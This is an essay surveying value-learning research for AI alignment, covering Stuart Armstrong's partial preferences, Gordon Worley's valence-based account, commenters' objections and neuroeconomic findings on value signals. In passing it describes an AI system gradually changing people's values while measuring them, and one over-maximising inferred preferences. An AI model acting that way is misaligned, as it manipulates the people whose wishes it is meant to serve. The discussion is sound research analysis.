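In this version, a mental model has properties that can take various values, and a state is a set of possible values. The person's judgement is a function J(s, s′) of two states. Its sign shows which state the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly, although Armstrong admits that the size is difficult to define. A separate function links each state to the possible worlds it describes. In Armstrong's gossip example, someone who values honesty imagines four friends and their love affairs, and may judge a state worse if one of the friends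 believes a lie about who is sleeping with whom.

A hypothetical is a short event that would make the person build a model and judge something in it, such as a question from a friend, an email, or an item on a television in the background. The person only has to think about it, not answer. Armstrong imagines collecting the judgements a person would make in response to every possible hypothetical over a period of, say, a week. For each judgement, the hypothetical has to be the first such intervention in that period. This restriction is meant to stop the AI system from gradually changing people's values when it is supposed to be measuring them.

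A one-step hypothetical is a question about something the person hasn't considered before, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong describes it as the smallest possible extrapolation. It only requires guessing how the person would react to a new problem, not what they would think if they were wiser or better informed.

A reader, Avturchin, asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up answers that they later rationalise. Armstrong replied that it would be a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict each other more than answers to familiar questions do, but he thought the pattern of contradictions would itself be informative. He considered later rationalisation irrelevant because the AI system would estimate what people would have answered without actually asking them.

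That reply works only if the system can predict the answers without asking. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes how much is lost if it can't. In the example, someone has to price a small violin, and the system knows, in theory, what the person would say at many times and in response to many phrasings of the question. The prices vary widely around an average of about 5.5, and they differ between morning, midday and evening, and according to whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. The system could give more weight to the evening prices because there are fewer of them, or try to determine which time of day best represents the person, or whether the liking for handmade things is genuine or fleeting. The person's meta-preferences would bear on all of these choices.

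In practice the system gets one or two answers before the questions change how the person feels about the violin. It would have to infer the rest from how the same person values other objects at other times of day. One reader doubted that the later answers are less reliable, since we usually think people's opinions improve the longer they consider a subject. Armstrong's preference for first reactions protects people from manipulation, but it also discards the opinions they form after more thought.

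First reactions can also be wrong about the future. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, Armstrong describes a person who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but believes today that they will want apples tomorrow. If asked today which fruit they will want tomorrow, this person will give the wrong answer even if they are honest. Armstrong calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

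Some answers also contain more than one proto-preference. Armstrong considers the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could go in to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% risk that all ten would die. If he thought, "No object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life," that would be a simple partial preference, with one model and one comparison. His actual reasoning is longer. He values medieval artefacts, and he cares about the millions who would appreciate this one. He doesn't much miss the relics that earlier fires destroyed, but he reminds himself to beware of status quo bias. The firefighters accepted such risks when they took the job, but they are probably young. He decides to treat a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death, and concludes that the relic isn't worth it.

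That conclusion isn't a preference in any single model, so Armstrong regards it as a collection of partial preferences, not a single partial preference. He regards the way of reasoning that combines them as a partial meta-preference, because it determines which considerations count. Many answers people give to serious questions are probably like this. An AI system that records "no, the firefighters shouldn't go in" as one component would miss what would change the answer, such as a lower risk or a more valuable relic.

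### The first formal definition and its failure

In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong tried to express a simple partial preference mathematically. He describes every possible world by the values of N variables, and calls the set of worlds X. A partial model divides the description in two:

- Y contains the foreground, the things the person is thinking about.
- Z contains the background, everything the person is leaving out.
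- A joining map, written +, takes a foreground y and a background z and returns a complete world y + z.

A partial preference picks out two foregrounds, y⁺ and y⁻, with the judgement that

for every z in Z, the world y⁺ + z is better than the world y⁻ + z.

Armstrong's example is deciding whether to run or walk home. The foreground might include how tired he is and how he would look to passers-by. Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe are in the background. If he prefers to run, that preference holds whatever Sweden's GDP is.

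This holds only within limits. Voyager 2 would affect his running speed if it were about to land on his head. Z therefore has to exclude backgrounds outside some reasonable range that people never spell out. Armstrong thinks people's grasp of this range is implicit, incomplete and often wrong. This doesn't matter for most everyday decisions. For example, someone can be wildly mistaken about the number of deaths from malaria and still decide correctly whether to run.

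The definition couldn't handle the ordinary thought that the more people smile, the better the world is. A partial preference contains only two foregrounds, so it can rank two people smiling above one, or three above two, but it can't put all three worlds in order. Armstrong could have used a separate partial preference for every pair of numbers, but that would have turned one simple thought into a very long list.

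In July 2019 he replaced the definition with a preorder, a ranking that is transitive and may leave some options uncompared. If w(n, v) is a world with n smiling people and background v, the thought about smiling becomes

w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m.

This handles any number of smiles, but preorders also allow many structures that hardly resemble a thought. They can even be circular, as in Armstrong's example of someone who believes Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. By September, in *Toy model piece #4*, he had returned to something closer to his original idea. A partial preference was now a one-to-one map that turns each world in some set into a slightly different, worse one. For "I prefer a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin", the map removes the ice cream and adds the kick. For the thought about smiling, the map would remove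 one smile, and applying it repeatedly would give the whole ranking.

The map also works when foreground and background can't be neatly separated. Armstrong considers a preference for larger populations, applied to an idyllic village, to the Earth and to a civilisation spread across the stars. Adding one person makes sense in all three, but adding a trillion people to the village doesn't give a possible world.

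One reader found that the new definition couldn't express "I prefer apples to bananas and peaches" as a single preference, since the map can't send the same apple to two fruits. Armstrong would split it into two preferences. Nobody had yet tested any of the definitions against how people think. When Armstrong introduced the preorder, he said that the right version would depend on how people model things in their heads, which mathematics can't determine.

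### Objections in the 2018 thread

The most thorough criticism came from a commenter in the thread under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, who had asked for the definition and found it "usefully specific". The commenter listed several serious problems with this approach to value learning, then said they were more optimistic about it than about any other.

The judgements depend on what the person knows and on their mistakes. Ruth judges that reading the message is better because, as far as she knows, it might be from the babysitter. An assistant that can already see it's an advertisement shouldn't copy her model of the situation. It should apply her way of building and judging models to what it knows. Mistaken beliefs cause more trouble. Suppose someone's ideas about engineering are wrong in a way that prevents them from inventing nanotechnology. An AI system that copies those ideas will make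 the same mistake. To avoid this, it has to somehow translate the person's judgements into its own model of the world.

Armstrong answered with a small model: if someone is drowning and it's easy to help, I should help them. The words "someone", "drowning" and "help" are vague labels for complex categories, and an AI system has to work out what they refer to before it can act. It can then help the person who holds the model carry out the rescue, or do it itself, with nanotechnology if necessary. Armstrong suspected that "I should help them" splits into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit for helping them".

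This deals with the person's position, because the judgement is about someone drowning and the system can act on it from anywhere. It also deals with mistakes about means, since the drowning person is better off rescued whether or not the rescuer understands nanotechnology. It doesn't help much when the category itself is mistaken. A man may think it better to keep the ghost in his attic happy, but there is no ghost, so the system has to guess whether he would still care about anything related. The split between helping and getting credit is a similar guess, which sounds right but rests on Armstrong's knowledge of people.

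The commenter also expected the models to fail in unusual cases. An AI system would search through many more possible actions than a person does, so it would apply the person's models to more situations that they don't suit. Armstrong replied that a preference is strong in the central examples of its categories and weakens towards the edges, where meta-preferences become more important. That would at least make the system cautious, but it doesn't determine what the system should do. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* gives the example of "I want to be healthy" and "I want my organs to stay in good condition", which lead to much the same choices today. With better technology, someone who holds the first might happily become a cyborg, while someone who holds the second might refuse. A reader of that post thought it enough for a system to recognise that its model may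 no longer apply and ask. This seems sensible when there is time to ask, although the violin example suggests that the question may influence the answer.

Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he compares it to physics. The discovery that the speed of light is the same for every observer broke some Newtonian concepts. He thinks that in such cases an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several, as with temperature. If "healthy" is like temperature, a person's present judgements won't determine which successor to use.

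Another objection concerns what gives a mental model its meaning. Ruth's model of the babysitter depends on her eyes, her memory, her habits, her phone and the people around her. The commenter asked why the model should keep working when an AI system replaces all of these with its own equipment. Armstrong also replied to this with the drowning example, but here the example mostly restates the task, because to establish what "drowning" refers to, the system must already understand the person's concepts about as well as another person would. The critic of his research agenda suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in this step and in extracting the model behind each judgement.

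Armstrong had claimed that neuroscience could already help identify people's inner models. The commenter pointed out that he hadn't named any techniques, and predicted that most neuroscientists would doubt that anyone could do this within ten years. Armstrong admitted that he might have been "a bit glib" and that the idea was at the science-fiction end of the spectrum for now. He still thought neuroscience could establish smaller things, such as that people are sincere when they say they regard anchoring as a bias. His main hope was more modest: even if researchers have to rely on what people say, the definition could help them work out when to distrust it.

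The objection with no real reply was that a label in someone's brain isn't necessarily her own judgement. When Ruth imagines that her husband finds the phone rude, her mental model of him contains a label that marks reading as worse. She may agree with him, or she may think he is being fussy. An observer who found the label would need a further rule for deciding whose judgement it is. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* includes people's models of other people among the fragments, so Armstrong knew that such labels exist, but he didn't explain how to tell them apart from the person's own. His later work on labelling modules suggests that any solution would need more assumptions about what makes a judgement the person's own.

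Armstrong did answer one part of this objection, about reflexes. He holds that only people's attitudes to their reflexes count, which follows from his definition if a reflex involves no model and no label. Ruth's hand moved before she noticed the sound, so she could not have consciously judged anything. But unlike a sneeze, her movement follows several years of learning that a buzz may bring something worth having. Her brain may already have ranked the phone above the conversation before she was aware of the sound.

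## Proto-preferences as choices made before awareness

The second account of proto-preferences in the 2018 thread starts with this early ranking. Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment and also uses the name G Gordon Worley III, almost certainly wrote the comment. It ends with a promise to expand on the idea elsewhere, and Worley explained the same idea in more detail in posts from 2019 and 2020.

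Armstrong describes a proto-preference as a judgement inside a mental model that already contains options. Worley asks where those options come from. In his comment under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he treats preferences as a way of answering "why do this and not that?" and notes that the question makes no sense until the mind has separated a "this" from a "that".

### Four layers

Perception is the lowest layer, and Worley's example is colour. The light reaching the eye contains far more detail than the colour a person sees, so the visual system has kept some differences and discarded others before the person is aware of it. He calls this the first time that we "make" a "choice" (the quotation marks are his). Nobody deliberates at this stage, and people don't usually think of it as something *they* do. It is a choice only in the sense that the same input could have led to a different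 experience.

The next layer records how well perception has gone. Worley thought the best explanation for why the mind settles on one reading of its input over another is that it minimises uncertainty. He added that this must allow for temporary increases in uncertainty. Someone who explores a new city without a map is more lost for an afternoon but finds their way more easily for years afterwards. On this view, the brain produces a signal that is positive when it has reduced uncertainty enough, negative when it has clearly failed to, and neutral when it is too close to call.

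Worley identifies that signal with the good, bad or neutral character of a sensation, which is also the beginning of feeling. The layers above it form because the brain's networks loop back on themselves, which lets the brain sense its own activity. It can therefore take a thought as input and judge it in the same way as a sound. Judgements about earlier judgements build up into what people call preferences.

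If Worley is right, the same process produces both the movement of Ruth's hand and her regret at bedtime, at different levels, so there is no sharp line between them.

### An illustration with numbers

Worley gave no worked example in 2018, but his 2019 version is specific enough to construct one. In that version, the brain either is a hierarchy of control systems or can be modelled as one. A thermostat is the standard example of a control system. It compares the temperature it measures with a set point, say 20 degrees, and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference, which is called the error.

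The numbers below are invented. Suppose Ruth's brain has three levels of controllers, and each one sends a good signal if its error is small, a bad signal if the error is large, and a neutral signal in between.

At the first level, two predictions compete to explain a noise. One is a buzzing phone, which should vibrate at about 170 cycles per second, and the other is a lorry idling outside, at about 60. The noise measures 165, so the errors are 5 and 105. If an error below 20 is good and one above 50 is bad, the phone prediction wins. Ruth hears a phone and is never aware that it could have been a lorry.

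The second level has two controllers. One tracks how many minutes a noise has gone unexplained. Its set point is 0. An error below 1 is good, and an error above 3 is bad. The other tracks how many of the last ten minutes Ruth has spent paying attention to her husband. Its set point is 9. An error below 2 is good, and an error above 3 is bad.

The third level counts the bad signals from the second, with a set point of 0. An error of 0 is good, 1 is neutral and 2 is bad. Ten minutes after the message arrives, the readings might be these:

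| Quantity | Phone in the hall | On the table, unread | Message read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a noise has gone unexplained | 0: good | 10: bad | 0: good |
| Minutes of attention to her husband | 9: good | 8: good | 5: bad |
| Bad signals from the second level | 0: good | 1: neutral | 1: neutral |

With the phone on the table, the two second-level controllers send opposite signals whether or not Ruth reads the message. Worley explains mixed feelings as a literal mixture of good and bad signals from different controllers in the same hierarchy. But the third level registers only "neutral" in both cases. If Ruth felt only the top signal, being torn would feel like not caring much. Worley's explanation therefore works only if the lower signals reach her awareness separately.

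If the same controllers respond when Ruth only imagines the three options, the top signal is best when she imagines leaving the phone in the hall. That is a judgement about judgements, like her thought at bedtime that she would rather not want to look. The hierarchy doesn't rank the other two options, because nothing in it sets how much an unexplained noise matters compared with a neglected husband.

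The hall also scores well because Ruth can't hear the buzz from there. This removes the first controller's error as effectively as explaining the noise would, which is slightly worrying because the babysitter could be calling about a fire.

### Are set points predictions?

In 2019 Worley replaced uncertainty with prediction error, the difference between the input a system predicts and the input it receives. A good signal now meant that the prediction error was small, and a bad signal meant that it was large. He thought this explained a wide range of experience. Familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict, their disappearance feels like a loss, and people whose behaviour is hard to predict seem creepy. He also warned that such explanations can easily turn into just-so stories, which fit any observation after the fact.

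The theory appealed to him because one simple mechanism, applied repeatedly, might produce all the complexity of human values. It would also let researchers measure values inside the brain, with far less guesswork than inferring them from behaviour requires.

Food and sex are awkward cases for the view that set points are predictions. The most persistent critic in the discussion, apparently the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, pointed out that many animals get far less sex than would satisfy them, so a set point for sex is a very bad prediction. It presumably evolved because animals with that set point had more offspring, and the same applies to sugar and other things that were scarce for our ancestors. The critic asked how minimising the error of a "prediction" differs from pursuing an arbitrary goal if the prediction can be wrong for a whole lifetime without changing.

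Another commenter clarified the problem with a test. A mental model is a prediction if someone adjusts it to fit the world, and an intention if they adjust the world to fit it. Worley accepted this and said he was happy to talk about set points instead. He later added that what he had in mind increasingly looked like the ordinary control systems that keep a body's state steady.

Treating set points as goals is a large concession, because the theory was originally meant to derive what is good for a person from how well the person predicts the world. Now it only describes how a brain pursues goals that came from somewhere else. An observer who learned that Ruth's brain reduces errors would still have to find out which errors it reduces.

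Wanting and predicting also affect plans in different ways. If Ruth predicts that the babysitter will cope, she can leave her phone in her coat. If she only *wants* the babysitter to cope, she has a reason to keep the phone within reach. Demski used this difference to argue that goals and beliefs are separate phenomena. Worley replied that they might just look different from the inside, because goals tend to lead to visible action and beliefs don't, but he admitted that this answer didn't satisfy him.

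Demski also doubted that fixing a prediction would turn it into a goal. In many predictive systems, each part adjusts to reduce its own error. If an engineer freezes one part so that it always gives the same output, its neighbours learn to ignore it, because a constant output carries no information. Nothing in such a system plans to make the frozen prediction come true. Another part would do that only if it treated the frozen part's error as a penalty and learned to avoid it, which is reinforcement learning again.

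One participant thought this was too strong, because someone who expects to hear "Happy Birthday" implicitly predicts the next thirty seconds, so the error signal at each moment can also concern the future. Worley replied that the hierarchy as a whole has no goal, and that some fixed parts have a lot of influence because of their position in the network. Either reply could be right, but neither includes a learning rule, and without one it's hard to tell whether the system would look for food or just keep predicting a meal.

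Demski and Worley also disagreed about curiosity. Programmers who build reinforcement-learning agents often reward them for reaching *unpredictable* states, because the agents then explore and learn more. Demski expected evolution to have produced the same kind of reward. Worley proposed a controller that monitors how many bad signals other controllers are sending. If there have been too few surprises lately, it sends a bad signal, which the person feels as restlessness.

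Demski replied that if ten other controllers each push away from surprise, this one would have to be stronger than all ten combined to have its way. He thought curiosity was more likely to follow the *change* in prediction error, so that people enjoy the feeling of making progress. This would explain why television static, which stays unpredictable, is dull, while music that sets up expectations and then breaks them can hold our attention. It seems a better explanation than Worley's, though Demski offered it as only one part of what people value.

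He also warned against reading too much into people's fondness for the familiar. Someone who loves a few dishes will eat them often, so their meals will be easy to predict, but they may like the food without liking the predictability.

### The dark room

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain works mainly by predicting its input and correcting its errors. A standard objection is the dark-room problem: a system that only tried to predict its senses could succeed by going into a dark, quiet room and staying there, because the absence of input is the easiest thing to predict. People don't do this. Putting the phone in the hall to avoid hearing it is a small version of going into the dark room.

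The usual answer, given by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, is that an animal has a built-in "expectation" of being fed, warm and in reasonable health. In the dark room it would soon be hungry, and its prediction errors would grow. Worley gives much the same answer when he says that some set points have to stay fixed. This explains why the animal would leave the room, but it relies on the kind of prediction that Demski regarded as a goal under another name.

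*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) makes the ambiguity precise. The post replies to a paper by William Ratoff, who had argued that an AI system built on predictive processing would probably be safe, because it would learn from human behaviour, and very little of that behaviour consists of taking over the world. According to the post, predictive processing specifies that a system minimises errors but leaves open what the errors are *between*:

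- If they are between the input and the predicted input, the system just imitates its data. It would be fairly safe but not much use, and it could fall into traps like the dark room.
- If they are between the present state of the world and a desired state, the system can pursue any goal that its designers or evolution put there.

Practical control systems of this type take the second form. They represent the desired state as a prior, a probability distribution over states of the world held before seeing any evidence. A prior can lead to the same choices as a utility function. Suppose Ruth's brain assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quiet dinner and 0.1 to an interrupted one, and acts to make its input as probable as possible. If we measure value by the natural logarithm of the probability, a quiet dinner is worth log(0.9) − log(0.1), or about 2.2, more than an interrupted one. A utility function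 with the same gap would lead Ruth to make the same choices.

But the 0.9 could also record that nine of her last ten dinners were quiet. In that case it shows what she is used to, not what she likes. An observer who found the number in her brain would have to decide which it was. Armstrong ran into this labelling problem when he tried to tell beliefs from preferences inside an algorithm, and calling everything a prediction makes the problem harder.

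Some people who like predictive processing don't use it to explain where goals come from. One defender in the 2019 discussion thought that the predictive machinery sits on top of much older control systems, such as hormones, and seeks bodily states that those systems define. This version seems the most plausible. It uses predictive processing to explain how brains perceive and plan, and explains motivation some other way.

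### From prediction error to valence

By the beginning of 2020, Worley no longer treated prediction error as central to his position. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he argues that human values are rooted in valence, the positive or negative character of a mental state. He still thought valence probably came from minimising prediction error, but his new claim could be true even if it didn't.

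Much of his case comes from *Valence and Value*, a 2018 paper by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Carruthers argues that the valence of pain, fear, joy and grief is a single natural kind, not a loose family of similar things. For example, the painkiller Tylenol dulls physical pain, the hurt of social rejection, and even pleasure. Expectations can strengthen or weaken both pain and pleasure, apparently through the same mechanisms. A moderate pain can feel pleasant if the person expected a worse one.

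Carruthers also thinks that valence makes options comparable. When people imagine their options, each one produces some positive or negative feeling, and these feelings can be added, subtracted and compared. Ruth has no obvious unit for comparing a worried babysitter with an offended husband, but imagining either one makes her feel bad to some degree.

Worley disagrees with Carruthers about how valence relates to value. Carruthers holds that valence represents value, roughly as an animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen without having the concept "thirty". Worley objects that this explains valence, which is simple, by something more complicated. He also rejects the view that valence is value, because it leaves no room for computation between the two. On his "constructive account", the brain builds values out of valence signals, and a value is what it is like to have a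 brain add up those signals.

He then turns this into a small mathematical model. Let x be a state of the world and h(x) the same state as Ruth perceives it. Each of her n control systems has a valence function v that assigns a number to what she perceives, and an aggregation function A combines the numbers into one:

U(x) = A(v₁(h(x)), v₂(h(x)), …, vₙ(h(x)))

Ruth prefers x to y when U(x) is greater than U(y).

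We can apply this to the second level of the earlier example, with +1 for a good signal and −1 for a bad one. If A adds the signals, the phone in the hall scores 2 and the other two options score 0. If A gives her husband double weight, the scores for hall, unread and read are 3, 1 and −1. If it gives the unexplained noise double weight instead, they are 3, −1 and 1. The valence signals are the same each time, so the ranking of the last two options depends on A, which Worley leaves unspecified.

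He lists other limitations. The model ranks every possible state of the world, which no finite brain could do, and he isn't sure whether that is a strength or a defect. It also describes a person at a single instant, although people take time to decide and the world changes as they do. He presents the model as a bet that future neuroscience will support the constructive account.

A reader raised the case of heroin. Most people don't want someone to drug them into bliss, but if they had grown up on a super-heroin, they would probably want more of it. The reader argued that a person is the product of a learning process that used valence as its training signal, not a machine for maximising valence. The preferences this process produces, such as not wanting the drug, are real even though they don't maximise the signal. An AI system would have to study behaviour to find out what these preferences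 are, which brings back most of the old problems.

Worley hoped that this was only partly true. He agreed that watching neurons is still watching behaviour, but thought it was so much more detailed that researchers could make do with weaker normative assumptions. He replied to similar worries elsewhere that whatever makes people refuse heroin must also happen in their brains, so a complete account of valence would include it.

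It would, but it would also include the bliss. Someone who imagines life as an addict may feel strongly negative valence, while the same person on the drug would feel strongly positive valence. Both signals come from the same brain, and measuring them more accurately doesn't show which one an assistant should act on.

Carruthers (2023) has a better answer. *On Valence* defends the view that valence represents the adaptive value of things, how good or bad they are for the organism. The rival theory he discusses treats valence as a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", aimed at the experience itself. He warns that if this theory is true and valence is behind every decision, people only ever choose in order to have certain experiences. On his own theory, a drug that produces positive valence without anything good happening is like a finger pushing up the needle of a fuel gauge. Worley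 can't easily use this comparison, because on the constructive account there is no independent value for valence to represent.

Carruthers's answer also has a drawback, since people don't always endorse what has adaptive value. Sugar and status may have helped our ancestors survive, but Ruth can still wish they attracted her less.

Carruthers's survey of the science also bears on Worley's layers because it supports the idea that evaluation begins before awareness. Valence can attach to something a person hasn't consciously noticed and help bring it to their attention, which may be how the buzz came to stand out from the conversation. However, Carruthers describes this stage as an appraisal of how good or bad something is, not as a measure of uncertainty.

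Valence may not have caused Ruth's hand to move. In the research Carruthers reviews, an appraisal triggers a movement and a feeling separately, so neither has to cause the other. But good or bad results strengthen or weaken the tendency to move over time, which is how habits form. Ruth's reach for the phone would then be better evidence of the valence of past messages than of how she felt that evening.

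Prediction errors are important in this research, but their role differs from the one Worley gave them. When an outcome feels better than expected, the brain raises the value it attaches to similar outcomes, and when it feels worse, the brain lowers that value. The error is the gap between expected and actual *valence*, so valence has to exist before there can be an error in it. The error also has a direction, so a large one can be enjoyable, as a pleasant surprise is.

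Carruthers now prefers to call valence a common scale instead of a common currency. People can weigh good against bad, but largely separate brain networks process the two, and he doesn't think they lie on one line with a neutral point in the middle. This view makes mixed feelings easier to understand than Worley's model does, where U(x) is a single number. It is harder to reconcile with Worley's early picture, in which good, neutral and bad were three ranges of one error. Carruthers knows of only two fully general philosophical theories of valence, his own and the command theory, and neither defines valence as prediction error.

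### Preferences as patterns in decisions

Worley made his most radical change in early 2020, when he stopped treating preferences as the source of decisions. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) describes a process in the person that generates decisions. Values are the inputs that determine the results of this process, and Worley's best guess is that they are valence. Preferences and meta-preferences are statistical regularities that an observer can find in what the person does, so they come causally after decisions.

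That sounds a lot like revealed preference, and Worley conceded that it was partly just a more detailed version. But an economist who sees Ruth read her messages at 73 dinners out of 100 infers a ranking and uses it to explain how often she reads them. For Worley, the 73 out of 100 *is* the preference, and whatever produced each decision explains it. If someone moves the phone to the hall and Ruth stops thinking about it, her preference has changed in his sense, even though the same process still generates her decisions.

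He thought this would mean preferences no longer had to meet two requirements that are hard to meet together. Economists want them to describe what people do, but also to be consistent enough for a utility function. If preferences are only patterns, they can be as inconsistent as people are. An AI system helping Ruth in new situations would need to learn her decision process, because a pattern in her past dinners doesn't by itself show what she would choose at a cinema.

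Worley allowed for one exception, which is that people can notice their own patterns, and what they notice can affect what they do next. Ruth, for example, looks back at a habit at bedtime and may act differently the next day because of it.

Charlie Steiner, another participant in AI alignment discussions, responded to the agenda with a list of points he approved of and points he objected to. He objected to the words "before" and "after". In his view, the decision process and the preferences are descriptions of the same physical system at different levels of detail. Even a "decision" can be found among the neurons only once we choose to describe the person as an agent who could have done something else. A commenter on an earlier version of the idea had given the example of a computer, which runs a video game because electric charge moves inside it, though the movement and the game happen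 at the same time.

Worley had largely agreed with that comparison, and he told Steiner that the objection was probably correct and that his own claim might be too strong. The objection does seem right about preferences, since a rate of 73 in 100 isn't another event that the hundred dinners cause. But Ruth's *knowledge* of her preferences does come after her decisions. She has to make some decisions before she can notice a pattern in them, and noticing it is an event with its own effects.

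Steiner was more sympathetic about valence. He thought Worley had made a good case that the brain plausibly uses a single currency to rate most decisions and predictions, but he didn't accept that this currency is what people mean by values. When Ruth says she values her marriage, she isn't referring to a signal in her head. Steiner wanted an AI system to learn values at the level where people talk about them, so he denied that Worley had reduced the problem to neuroscience. Worley answered that the problem was still partly one of neuroscience, because the higher level isn't enough by itself.

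The decision process may be harder to model than what it produces, even if it is the right target. Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the agenda for his Alignment Newsletter, said it wasn't obvious that modelling what generates a thing is easier than modelling the thing. He found human beings much easier to model than evolution, which generated them. He also said that he judges his friends' intentions using a general understanding of how people work as well as their behaviour, and that he would want similar extra knowledge about an AI system, such as what its training had encouraged.

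Worley agreed that modelling the generator is "definitely harder". He wanted to do it anyway because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone tries hard to maximise it. Preferences inferred from behaviour are only a rough measure of what people care about, and a very capable AI system that maximised them would go far beyond the situations in which they were accurate. Shah replied that Worley kept asserting this problem was severe without arguing for it.

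Worley's most concrete argument was about preferences that haven't shown up in behaviour yet. If Ruth has never been offered a phone that screens her messages, we can't tell from a record of her dinners whether she would want one. Someone who understood how her preferences arise might be able to predict it.

This is a good reason to look at the generator, but doing so doesn't require a model of the whole brain, and Shah's comparison with evolution is less decisive for a smaller target. Reading the dial on a thermostat is quicker than working out its setting from a year of room temperatures, and modelling every atom in the device would be much slower than either. Which comparison fits Ruth better depends on whether her brain contains anything like a dial, a quantity that researchers can locate and read without first understanding everything around it.

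## How the brain turns value signals into a choice

The best candidate for such a dial is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind the lower middle of the forehead. Neuroscientists usually measure its activity with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neurons firing. Vikram Chib and colleagues had people put a value on money, snacks and trinkets. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024), activity in one part of the vmPFC tracked how much people were willing to pay for all three kinds of good.

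Other experiments add smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes to the list. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions whether people have a common currency of value at all, but it accepts that the vmPFC and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, appear to encode the subjective value of all of these. It also cites evidence that the back of the vmPFC tracks the rate at which people trade money for views of attractive faces.

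If Ruth's brain has a common currency, it can place a worried babysitter and an offended husband on one scale. Sripada (2026) defends the view that the brain has such a currency in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. By his fairly demanding standard, the scale has to represent how *much* better one option is, so a ranking alone doesn't qualify. One of his arguments is that a common currency is more economical. If a brain stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of ten goods, it would need 45 rates and would have to change nine of them if one good turned out to be useless, whereas a brain that stored ten values would have to change only one.

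Pooled studies support the value signal, but the findings vary between studies. *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (2026) covers choices like €20 today or €30 next month. Activity related to subjective value was most consistent in the striatum, where 62.5% of the studies reported it within 10 millimetres of the same spot. The vmPFC also showed a significant cluster. More than a third of the studies reported no such activity near the striatal peak, although small studies often miss real effects.

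None of these regions seems to be reserved for value. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found that part of the vmPFC also belongs to the default mode network, which becomes more active when people have no task to do. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) reported that, in 18 people, vmPFC activity followed how good or bad an expected outcome was. Activity in the lower striatum followed both this value and salience, which is high for very good and very bad outcomes alike. If Ruth's striatum responds to the buzz, it may be because the message could matter and not because she would like it.

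The brain does not represent all value on a single scale. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024) reports some value signals that depend on which sense an option appeals to and others that don't. In *Economic value in the Brain*, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) warn that studies across this literature use so many different tasks and stimuli that the mixture may distort which regions appear to matter.

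So neuroscientists have found something like one of the proposed lower layers. This signal resembles Armstrong's better-or-worse label more than Worley's choices in perception, because people in these experiments are fully aware of the snack. The signal corresponds only to the label, so a high reading in the vmPFC doesn't show what Ruth was imagining when she judged reading the message to be better.

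### Predicting choices from people who weren't choosing

A value signal would be most useful to an observer if it existed before any choice. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel tested this with food in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014). They recorded people's brain responses to foods while the people weren't deciding anything, fitted a model that linked those responses to choices, and used it to predict choices that hadn't been used to fit it. The model worked to some extent for new foods and for new groups of people. They claim only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible.

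In a similar experiment, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012, *Appearance Matters*) had people choose between foods in different packages. The best prediction from brain activity was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, which gives an idea of the accuracy to expect. The right comparison is with the best possible accuracy, which is below 100% because choices vary randomly. If Ruth reads her messages at 73 dinners out of 100, an observer who knew her values exactly but couldn't foresee the random variation would be right 73% of the time.

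The location of the activity that predicted choices is more worrying than the percentage. The striatum responded more strongly to the packages people preferred, but the successful predictions came from a visual area and a frontal area that earlier work had linked to healthy eating. The visual area may have responded to a colour or shape that happened to go with preference. Its activity would then predict choices in this experiment but not in one with different packages.

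Recordings from single neurons have finer resolution than brain scans. *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* (2020) describes rats that could drink water or sugar water. Over a session, their preference shifted towards sugar water. Even on trials when only one drink was available, certain neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region next to the striatum, responded less and less to water and more and more to sugar water. This activity correlated strongly with what the rats preferred when they did have a choice. The signal therefore followed the rats' preference as it changed with their state, rather than reflecting a fixed ranking of the drinks.

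All of these methods use choices to interpret brain activity. If some of Ruth's choices are lapses, a model fitted to them will learn to predict her lapses, and a better scanner would make those predictions more accurate. An assistant can use the method to predict what Ruth would choose if it offered her a phone that screens her messages, but it would still need a normative assumption to treat that prediction as what she *wants*.

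### From a difference in value to a decision

A pair of values doesn't make a choice by itself. The most common account of how one leads to the other is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in the 1970s for decisions about memory. In this model, evidence for one option over the other accumulates, with random noise, until there is enough to act on. If x is the evidence so far in favour of option A over option B, then over a short time Δt it changes to

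x + k(V_A − V_B)Δt + s√Δt · ε

V_A and V_B are the values of the options, k converts the difference between them into a rate of drift, and s sets the amount of noise. ε is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve at every step. The process starts at x = 0. The person chooses A when x reaches an upper bound a, and B when it reaches −a. If v stands for the drift rate k(V_A − V_B), the model implies that

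P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

(tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v = 0 the mean time is a²/s².)

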